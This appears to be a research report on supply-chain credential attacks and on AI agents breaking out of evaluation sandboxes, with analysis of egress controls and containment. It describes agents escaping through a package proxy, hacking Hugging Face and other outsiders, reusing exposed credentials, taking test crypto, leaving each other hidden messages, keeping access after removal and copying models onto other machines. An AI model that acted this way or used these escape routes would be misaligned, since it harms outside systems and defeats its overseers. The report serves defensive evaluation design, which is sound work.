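The earlier thefts took much longer to discover. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the Reviewdog action was compromised for less than two hours on 11 March. Investigators found this compromise only by working backwards from tj-actions. The SpotBugs maintainer learned of the malicious activity on 21 March, 15 weeks after the theft, and then replaced all their tokens.

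The tj-actions maintainers revoked their stolen token and said they would stop using personal access tokens, as Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports. Projects had to replace any credentials they had leaked. These included AWS keys, npm tokens and private encryption keys, according to The Record's *GitHub restores code following malicious changes to tj-actions tool*. GitHub found no evidence that anyone had broken into its own systems.

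### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

Shai-Hulud, a worm that copied itself through npm packages, automated this kind of spread. When a developer or a pipeline installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of any packages it could change with that token, according to Wiz, a cloud security company.

The worm also looked for GitHub tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). It posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them.

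Wiz connects the September wave to an earlier attack on Nx, a software build tool, in which attackers stole GitHub tokens. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that the September attacker used npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack and is suspected of also using stolen GitHub tokens to get more. A theft from one service could therefore give an attacker publishing rights on another.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September, and the security company Socket disclosed it the next day. GitHub removed the infected packages from npm and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the malware. The attacker had also sent stolen credentials to a free collection service, which soon stopped accepting them because it allowed only 100 requests. The credentials could still be read in pipeline logs.

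A second version became public on 24 November, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*. It used victims' GitHub tokens to create public repositories for the stolen credentials, so it did not need an outside collection service. According to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, it could infect up to 100 packages per victim and had a new destructive function. The infected packages included some from the companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

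Revoking the leaked tokens took weeks. On 1 December, more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*. By 28 December, more than 90% of the npm tokens and more than 95% of the GitHub tokens had stopped working, but Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found that important cloud and AI credentials were still exposed. GitHub runs npm as well as its own service, which probably made the npm and GitHub tokens easier to revoke.

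An infected code-editor extension from another victim, the AsyncAPI project, also remained available for a month. AsyncAPI published a clean version on 24 December, the day after Wiz reported the problem. Editors with the infected version then updated automatically, which removed most of the remaining infections.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that is used in build pipelines. The group then moved on to other open-source projects, according to *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), an advisory from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

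TeamPCP altered components that run the Trivy scanner in pipelines, so workflows ran the group's code even though the release information looked unchanged. It also distributed an infected copy of Trivy through official channels. On 24 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that these versions stole credentials and were available from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

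TeamPCP published the malicious versions of LiteLLM directly on PyPI, the Python registry, so it must have obtained publishing access. That access probably came from a pipeline that ran the infected scanner, though the order of events does not prove it. Organisations that used the affected versions had to treat every credential those versions could reach as stolen. In July, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original intrusion (NopalCyber, 2026).

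AI agents have also used build pipelines and registries to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and OpenAI's agents triggered a workflow at Hugging Face. Neither case started a chain of stolen publishing credentials like Shai-Hulud's. Human attackers can also gain access through an AI agent. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* links to a report of a weakness that could let attackers take over a bug-sorting agent through prompt injection.

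### How many projects were affected?

Reports of these attacks often give the number of projects that could have been affected, which may be far higher than the number actually affected.

| Attack | Potentially affected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | More than 23,000 repositories using the action | 218 repositories that leaked credentials |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Everyone who installed an infected package | More than 500 infected packages |
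| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Everyone who installed an infected package | 754 infected packages by 26 November |
| TeamPCP, 2026 | More than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipeline runs | No reliable total |

The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the tj-actions action. Only 614 had run the affected workflow during the attack, and 218 of those leaked credentials, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Those 218 are about 1% of the 23,000 repositories usually cited. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted the relevant logs when GitGuardian did its own count.

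SecurityWeek gives a much larger figure, reporting that 160,000 projects use tj-actions directly or indirectly. But Gil and colleagues were counting projects several steps removed from the Reviewdog action, and most of those projects probably never ran the attacker's code.

Early counts of Shai-Hulud infections differed because the worm was still spreading and researchers were still finding infected packages. On 23 September, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported more than 180, and CISA reported more than 500. The November figure of 754 comes from Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025).

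The number of repositories is a poor measure of the number of victims in the November wave. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack* counted more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data, but only about 350 users owned them. A month later, Wiz counted more than 12,000 compromised machines. Pipelines often use a new machine for each run, so some victims probably had many machines in that count.

Estimates of the number of stolen credentials vary even more. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0's impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* reports about 400,000, including unchecked strings. Of these, a scanning tool could confirm that about 10,000 worked. GitGuardian removed duplicates and found 2,463 valid credentials in the ten most common categories. These were about two-thirds of all the credentials it validated, which implies a total of roughly 3,700.

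The figures for TeamPCP are the least certain. CloudSEK, a security company, reconstructed which organisations and pipeline runs might have been exposed, and NopalCyber warns that the result is not a count of confirmed victims.

### Pinned versions and short-lived credentials

A pipeline can refer to an action by a version label, which the action's owner can move to different code, or pin it to the unchangeable fingerprint of one exact version. The tj-actions attacker moved the labels of most existing versions to malicious code, so pipelines that used those labels ran it without any visible update. Pinning protected some of the projects that ran the action that day, but when GitGuardian examined code changes that included tj-actions, only 30% pinned it.

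Pinning may not cover other components that the pinned action fetches, and a project that updates its pin during an attack can pin the malicious version. GitHub therefore advises maintainers to be suspicious when outsiders propose changes to pins.

Short-lived credentials probably helped limit the damage from tj-actions. GitGuardian found 603 leaked credentials, and 77% of them were temporary GitHub tokens that expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. When GitGuardian tested the leaked credentials, it could confirm only 1% as valid. Quick repairs by the owners also helped, as did the attacker's choice to leave the credentials in logs, where collecting them took time.

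After the September wave, GitHub announced in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it would limit the lifetime of npm publishing tokens to seven days. This should stop thieves from saving a token for months, as the SpotBugs thief did, but a week still gives a worm plenty of time to spread.

Trusted publishing goes further by removing the stored publishing token. The pipeline proves its identity to the registry each time it publishes, so a worm that searches the pipeline finds no lasting token to reuse elsewhere. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and npm in July 2025. If a package suddenly stops using it, users can take that as a warning that someone may have published the package with a stolen token.

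An intruder who controls the pipeline can still publish through it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package with a valid trusted-publishing record. Such a record identifies the pipeline that published a package but does not show that the maintainers meant to publish it.

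### Human review, scanning and delays

Human review can help with that problem. Under npm's staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, so an intruder who controls the pipeline also needs the maintainer's approval. In the tj-actions attack, the attacker added malicious code to a routine automatic update, and the project accepted it without human review. In AISI's test, by contrast, a human maintainer rejected the agent's malicious change.

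Staged and trusted publishing are the strongest of GitHub's new protections, but they are optional and many projects have not adopted them, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

Registry scanning works without help from package maintainers. GitHub scans every version of every npm package, and hundreds of the packages published each day contain malicious code. A person checks each detection before GitHub acts on it, because npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and even a 1% error rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate ones.

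Blocking known signs of the malware helped stop the September worm, but a changed version in November still infected hundreds of packages within days, and similar worms continued into 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that a variant called ChainDrop had infected more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a count three times as high. Scanning can shorten an attack, but a new version may spread before scanners recognise it.

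GitHub has therefore made it harder for a new package to spread quickly. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes two of the changes. GitHub's update tool now waits three days before proposing a new version, and the latest npm release does not, by default, run packages' installation scripts, which Shai-Hulud relied on.

The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for less than five and a half hours, so waiting three days before installing new releases would have avoided them. The same wait would not have protected pipelines that used version labels for tj-actions, because the attacker changed the code that old labels pointed to. A delay also works only if someone detects the malware in the meantime.

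Some developers would prefer package authors to sign their work with their own keys. One critic quoted by InfoQ bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. He could have used it to reset the author's password and send code to roughly 70,000 companies, and a three-day delay would not have stopped him. Another developer replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. This is true if the pipeline holds the signing key, as it often would for convenience. Keeping the key on the author's machine would avoid this problem, but npm has declined for a decade to add author signing because it might discourage contributors.

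## Which routes to access and resources are realistic for an agent under test?

Agents under test have tried nearly every type of route that human intruders have used, and most of those routes worked at least partly. In the table below, a workload is any program or job that runs on a server.

| Route | Seen in human cases | Attempted by agents | Succeeded for agents | Control that would have closed the route |
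|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network left open | Only inbound, at Capital One | Yes | Yes, for several developers' agents | Block outbound traffic by default and test the block from inside |
| Shared internal service | No close match | Yes | Yes, through OpenAI's package proxy and web cache | Remove the service, or its internet connection |
| Exposed third-party credentials | Yes, mainly AWS keys on GitHub | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face and other services | The owner revokes them; the evaluator blocks the outside service |
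| Credentials held by a compromised workload | Yes, Capital One and Shai-Hulud | Yes | Yes, inside Hugging Face | Give the workload narrower permissions |
| Publication to a package registry | Yes, Shai-Hulud and LiteLLM | Yes | Partly; security vendors' scanners installed the package | Block uploads to public registries |
| Build workflow | Yes, tj-actions and Trivy | Yes | Partly; the agents' code ran but reached no release | Keep credentials and outside connections away from unreviewed changes |
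| Free accounts and hosting | Yes, Shai-Hulud's public repositories | Yes | Yes, though sign-up checks stopped some attempts | Allow only a few sites, without permission to post |
| Deception of a person | Apparent preparation only, in the AWS mining campaign | Yes | No | Block messages to outsiders |
| Payment | Yes, by fraud or at a victim's expense | Yes | Not with real money | Give agents no funds and no access to payment services |

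A "yes" means that the route worked at least once, not that it usually works. The human column draws on only a handful of well-documented cases. Phishing rarely appears in them, for example, although human intruders use it routinely.

### Which routes need a new software flaw?

An open network and a shared internal service matter most because many of the other routes depend on them. An agent that can't reach the internet can't log in to a stranger's account, publish a package, email anyone or pay for anything, but it may still be able to misuse credentials inside the evaluator's own systems.

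An agent on an open network can reach the internet without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI (2026) attributes its incident in Irregular's environment to a misconfiguration, and its model did not need a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). Once online, the model appeared to exploit a basic weakness in a real website, and it also found and used credentials for the site. btw.media reports that Anthropic's July incidents likewise involved basic weaknesses and no zero-days. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers put much of the blame on tasks that were too hard or impossible and on minor operational mistakes. Those mistakes gave the agents access to the whole internet.

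The shared internal service, a package proxy, is the clearest case of a route that required finding new flaws. OpenAI's agents could leave each other messages on the proxy with their existing credential, but they had to find flaws in it to take control.

An intruder needs a new flaw to get a workload's credentials from some victims but not others. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to get them, whereas the Capital One intruder needed only a misconfigured firewall. Once an intruder has the credentials, overly broad permissions may be enough to extend the attack.

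The other routes require at most a mistake by someone. Some require no mistake, since anyone who passes the sign-up checks can open a free account and anyone can email a stranger. Agents can also make mistakes that other agents can use. OpenAI reports that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

A route that depends on an undiscovered flaw should give evaluators little reassurance, because they are testing these agents on their ability to find flaws. Besides the flaws that let them out, OpenAI's agents found one that let them replace a trusted container image in the proxy's storage with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the substitute, but a job that requested the trusted image could have received the substitute instead. Evaluators can check only for known oversights before a test starts, so it is safer to assume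 that the service also has a flaw nobody has found.

### What the public record does not show

As of mid-October 2026, there was no public evidence that an agent had bought lasting computing power, or copied its own model to outside machines, during an evaluation.

Agents took computing power without paying for it. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and in a Modal customer's container, mostly to reach more systems and data. They also created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, in OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI says the load balancers may have exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. There is no public evidence that agents ran a model on any of the machines they took over.

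The agents' access sometimes outlasted their runs. OpenAI points out that later agents could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, without keeping a program running on the package proxy, because earlier agents had left key material there.

To copy itself, an agent would need its model's weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model. These are usually not in the sandbox, so escaping the sandbox doesn't give the agent a copy of them. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), no agents left OpenAI's network. This can be true only in the sense that the models kept running there, because the agents' commands ran on other companies' machines.

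The closest thing to a successful payment happened outside a hacking test. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports that the agent took test tokens, which are not meant to have market value. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that it searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were public and used the funds to pay a transaction fee. It is unclear whether the agent would have used an exposed credential in this way to spend real money.

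In another disputed case, ROME, an experimental agent from researchers affiliated with Alibaba, reportedly diverted computing power from the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Some observers suspect a person was responsible. Even if the report is accurate, the agent misused computing power it already had and did not acquire more.

The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring because developers have been slow to find and disclose incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face attack,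 whether it knew of similar cases. A run from the summer of 2026 may have gone further than anyone has reported.

### Tests of acquiring resources and self-copying

RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI introduced in 2025, tests these abilities in controlled settings. It divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining computing power, money and a model's weights, installing a copy of the model on new machines, and keeping it running. According to AISI, in some tasks the agent must pass the identity checks that financial services require or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

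Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families in the original study, which counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7% of them would still pass about half the time. The score therefore overstates how reliably a single agent would succeed, but it is reasonable for evaluators, who may run the same task thousands of times.

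AISI later published results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI used simplified versions of real services, and it warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

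The incidents of 2026 look almost like the reverse of those results. Agents failed to pay for anything with real money but were good at taking over machines and regaining access after defenders removed them. The models were newer, which explains some of the difference. Real payment services also require things that an agent under test normally lacks, such as a working card. A simulated service can imitate that obstacle, but the benchmark's designers have to decide how hard to make it.

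RepliBench scores each step separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent on one machine to break into another, find login details there, and install a working copy of a model along with the software that lets it act as an agent. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests.

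The open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. The researchers left out runs in which the model refused, but the last column below includes them.

| Model | What it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success across all runs (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% | 73% |
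| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when the aim is to measure ability, but it matters a lot for GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs. Models improved quickly between generations. Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4, and developers have released stronger models since.

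Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy, which did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. In repeated tests of the larger Qwen model, copies succeeded 9% of the time at the second machine and 6% at the third.

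These tests were much easier than the real world. Each target had one simple vulnerability and no other defences. The researchers told the models to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would choose to. They also supplied the machines, all with expensive chips capable of running the models. An ordinary web server probably wouldn't have such chips. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent could find or pay for suitable computing power by itself.

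*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compares RepliBench with another 2025 study, in which a model often copied itself after researchers gave it direct access to the target. The review concludes that neither study shows sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Air and colleagues have since combined hacking with copying, but those two obstacles remain largely untested.

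Self-replication now influences release decisions less than it once did. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for one of its main levels of safeguards.

### How far does the comparison with human intruders hold?

Human cases are a good guide to what can happen once someone has a working credential, because the service can't distinguish an agent from a human thief. They are a weaker guide to how an agent would obtain one, because a human intruder normally starts on the internet and tries to get into a company, while an agent under test starts inside the test environment and has to get out. The Capital One and Snowflake cases are therefore little help in judging whether a package proxy is safe.

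An agent under test also differs from a human thief in scale. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In July, it reported three incidents, which btw.media says involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A thief working by hand would have little use for a method that worked so rarely, but an evaluator who launches 100,000 similar runs should expect about four of them to end in an intrusion.

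Each agent can try a different approach and share what works with the others, as OpenAI's agents did through the package proxy. Human attackers can also automate their work, as Shai-Hulud's author did, but a conventional worm mostly repeats what its author programmed.

Thieves tend to choose victims with money or valuable data, and they have reason to give up when an attack costs more than it is likely to earn. The agents had a different motive, so they chose targets that seemed relevant to their task. They targeted one company because its name matched a fictional one, and Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test. An organization outside the test therefore can't assume it is safe just because it has nothing worth stealing. The threat of prison, which might deter a human intruder, doesn't obviously deter an agent.

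Motive may also help explain why agents haven't acquired lasting computing power. An agent trying to find a flag has little use for mined cryptocurrency or a server that keeps running after the test ends. Human thieves want both, and have repeatedly started large numbers of machines using only stolen AWS keys. The agents' record doesn't show that they are unable to do the same. They might behave very differently if a task rewarded them for having more money or computing power.

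Unlike the victims of human intruders, evaluators write the agent's instructions, can read its transcript, and can stop all the runs at once. AISI shut down its test within an hour of the alert, whereas npm's administrators had no direct way to stop the people behind Shai-Hulud. But stopping the runs does not remove what the agents have left on other people's systems.

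## How well does control of outbound traffic hold?

Most routes open to an agent under test start with an internet connection. Evaluators limit that connection through egress control, a set of rules on which outside destinations a system may contact. In July 2026, OpenAI's block on direct connections held, but its agents got out through the package proxy, which the rules allowed them to use.

### From no network to open access

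With no network, the agent has only the software and files that the evaluator put in the sandbox beforehand. It can't harm an outsider unless it breaks out of the sandbox, but it also can't download a missing tool, read current documentation or install a package that the task needs. The evaluator still has to trust the sandbox and the configuration that turned the network off. Sandboxes described as closed often keep one or two small services, such as the name-lookup service that METR leaves reachable by default. Such a service is also a risk if it passes requests to outside servers.

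The next step is to allow only a connection to the model, which agents need if they run as complete programs inside the sandbox. This rules out the same work as having no network, and the evaluator has to trust the service that relays the model calls. In AISI's experiment with OpenClaw, a single request to such a service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent worked out a timeline of the institute's research. The agent also inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. None of this let the agent out of the sandbox, but it would help an agent that was trying to escape.

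A list of approved destinations lets the agent reach, say, a package registry and a documentation site, and blocks everything else, including the email providers, file-transfer sites and anonymity network that agents used in July. The agent can't do open-ended research or use tools hosted somewhere the evaluator didn't expect. But the evaluator still has to trust everything an approved site can do. PyPI and GitHub allow uploads as well as downloads. Some sites also fetch other pages for their visitors, and OpenAI reports that one of its agents used such a site to collect data from Hugging Face.

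A filtering proxy inspects each request, so it can allow reading and refuse posting. It could let an agent download a tool from GitHub and stop it from opening an account there. Tasks that require logging in or submitting something become impossible. The evaluator has to trust the proxy's software and hope that the rules cover every case, and the record so far is poor:

- On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI restricted the types of request that agents could send to its package proxy. Agents got out through it on 8 July.
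- Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it fetched web pages with.
- AISI added a proxy to hide its identity from OpenClaw, and the agent simply connected to outside services directly. A filter does nothing about traffic that can go around it.

A store of copied packages or web pages can be stricter or looser than a filter, depending on how it is filled. If the evaluator fills it in advance and then disconnects it, the agent can't reach anything beyond it, but someone has to guess what the agent will need. If the store fetches missing items on demand, it is a proxy that keeps copies, with a proxy's weaknesses. OpenAI's package proxy worked this way. On 13 July, agents got it to fetch a package they had placed on an outside service, and used that package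 to take control of the proxy. Agents can also use a store shared by several runs to pass messages between them. After OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, agents did this by writing messages in folder names.

Monitored open access is the loosest arrangement. It blocks nothing in advance, so it doesn't prevent useful work, but the evaluator has to rely on quick monitoring and on the agent showing restraint. When tests of unreleased models need the internet, Anthropic now wants to establish first whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

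### Why a permitted service undoes the block

A firewall generally allows or blocks a connection based on its source and destination. OpenAI's rules allowed the sandbox to connect to the package proxy and the proxy to connect to the internet, so an agent that could make the proxy request a web page could read that page without breaking either rule.

OpenAI could have narrowed this path by limiting where the proxy itself could connect. The agents used the proxy to reach a public bug-tracking site, so it cannot have been restricted to package registries. Even with that restriction, an agent may be able to send data out as well as bring it in, because anyone can publish on a public registry, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

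The safer fix is to avoid giving the agent access to any service that has its own internet connection. Where that is impractical, the evaluator should treat the service as part of the sandbox boundary, test it as rigorously as the rest of the boundary, and give each run a separate copy. Package management software is seldom handled this way because its users are normally trusted colleagues.

### Rules that the agent cannot rewrite

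Whether a rule holds also depends on which machine enforces it. If the firewall runs inside the container or virtual machine, an agent with root access there can switch it off. The agent that OpenAI blocked on 9 July had root access to its virtual machine, so the block was probably enforced outside it.

By 19 July, agents could change parts of the network boundary, and did so by creating load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. Blocking a sandbox's outbound traffic does little if the agent can take over an account that is allowed to create new connections. OpenAI has since blocked anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers in that environment. It has also announced controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

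An evaluator can get much of this protection by managing the outer firewall from a separate cloud account and keeping every credential for that account off the test machines. A cluster's administrator can usually rewrite the rules that the cluster enforces, so a second set of rules inside the same cluster adds less protection than it seems to.

### Containers and virtual machines

Network rules depend on the agent staying where the evaluator put it. An ordinary container is a weak way to ensure this because it shares the host's kernel.

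*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks had a known weakness planted in the container or the software around it. The agent had to read a file on the machine running the container. That machine was itself a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeded was still contained. Each model had five attempts at each task.

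Models in the first round easily got through common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model solved any task in the top two. Many attempts cost about a dollar. In the second round, which was under way less than two months after the paper first appeared, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. It failed in only 14 of about 90 attempts, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14. Mythos Preview had 40 times the original token budget, which may account for part of the improvement.

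The agents in this study knew they were in a container and were told to escape. Every weakness was already public, and nobody was watching for intruders. The results therefore don't show how likely an agent is to escape a patched, carefully configured container, but they do mean that one overlooked mistake is probably enough. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes are easy to make in improvised evaluation software. The benchmark had them too, and during its development models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login details on the virtual machine.

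Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a plain container alone. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

That is good advice, but there is much less evidence on how well virtual machines contain the same agents. The benchmark left out attacks on the hypervisor. AISI used virtual machines in its July test and they held, but AISI saw no agent try to break out, so this was not a hard test. OpenAI's agents did escape from a container to its host on 19 July, using a recently published flaw, and the benchmark measures similar escapes. Anthropic is now having unreleased models attack its virtual machines to find weaknesses.

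### Which incidents would each measure have prevented?

The table assumes that each measure is switched on and works, which is exactly what went wrong in Irregular's environments.

| Measure | OpenAI's package proxy | Irregular's open network | AISI's deliberate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Yes, if it covered the proxy too | Yes | Yes |
| Model connection only | Yes, unless agents broke the model service | Yes | Yes |
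| Approved destinations | No; the proxy was approved | Yes, for an exercise that needed no outside sites | Partly; GitHub might have been on the list |
| Filtering proxy | Probably not; agents got past the July restrictions | Probably | Mostly, if it refused posts and sign-ups |
| Stored copies, filled in advance | Yes, if the store was offline | Yes | Yes |
| Monitored open access | Only if the monitor was fast enough | Only if the monitor was fast enough | Only if the monitor was fast enough |
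| Two independent network layers | No, if both allowed the proxy | Probably; both would have had to fail | No, if AISI had opened both |
| Virtual machine around the container | No | No | No; AISI already had one |
| Connection test before the run | No; direct connections were blocked | Yes, if it covered the target machines | No; AISI knew the network was open |

Only the three strictest arrangements (no network, a model connection alone, and an offline store) do well in every column, and they also remove the most realism. A better virtual machine would not have prevented any of the three incidents, although it might have kept the 19 July agents out of OpenAI's cluster.

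Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, told Axios that concentrating on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for holes. Her argument is persuasive for barriers made of complicated software, such as a package proxy, which probably always has another flaw. It is less persuasive for removing a connection altogether, because that leaves an agent far less software to attack. Most of the 2026 incidents also didn't require a flaw in the barrier, because the network was already open.

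### Testing the boundary before a run

Anthropic concluded in July that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal Irregular's open connection sooner. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent's container had direct internet access, so a single attempt to load a public website from inside it would have exposed the problem.

The same test could have missed the connection in the two incidents where agents got online through their target machines. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test from every machine the agent might take over, including the targets.

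A saved result would also let the developer check later which runs had been online. Anthropic had trouble establishing this. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that had internet access, and it came across them only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

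Anthropic now asks for much more than a connection test before an evaluation. The model being evaluated should first examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this rehearsal closely and run it with the internet disconnected, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants the rehearsal to be long, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

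A long rehearsal might still miss a flaw like the ones in OpenAI's proxy, since agents needed about two days to get through the rebuilt version. Time is also short in commercial testing, where Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves at least thousands of simulations. A contractor on that schedule will be tempted to skip a two-day rehearsal unless the developer pays for the time and waits for the result.

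### What has changed, and what is still a promise

OpenAI made some changes within days of discovering the July attack. It initially blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research environment, moved every workload there into small virtual machines and eventually removed the package proxy. It also announced a design with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that a mistake in one would not open the network.

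Much of that design was unfinished when OpenAI published it in late August. The company wrote that outbound access "is being restricted" and that supporting services "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced". OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, but they may still use a service that supplies cached web pages if a specific workflow requires it. Some other workloads may fetch live pages through the same service. Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's earlier web cache in May, so this service seems the most likely source of a new indirect path. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that the new controls work. Redwood Research states that its investigation with METR did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation.

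Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. It admits that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by contractors. For those, it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Since August, its default for cyber evaluations has been a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and can connect only to the model. The default also requires keys to be kept outside the sandbox and a check before every evaluation. Anthropic says it follows these rules itself and had them in place when it resumed outside testing.

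Anthropic has published one result beyond its policy statements. It ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, which it was still fixing on 31 August, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is Anthropic's own finding, and the monitors may have missed cases, but it fits the pattern of the summer, when ordinary mistakes were more common than broken barriers.

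AISI had written sandboxing guidance long before its incident. Its protocol rates isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host machine and the network, and its toolkit offers virtual machines for high-risk tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research have adopted its sandboxing software. In July, AISI's cyber ranges, where agents were trying to hack systems, had strong host isolation but almost no network isolation. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

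AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and said in August that it was building finer controls into the ranges. Anthropic provided some outside confirmation in October, writing that open access had been standard in AISI's cyber testing and "is no longer".

Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new containment process. The company maintains that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, so the ban may not last. It has promised a white paper on best practice.

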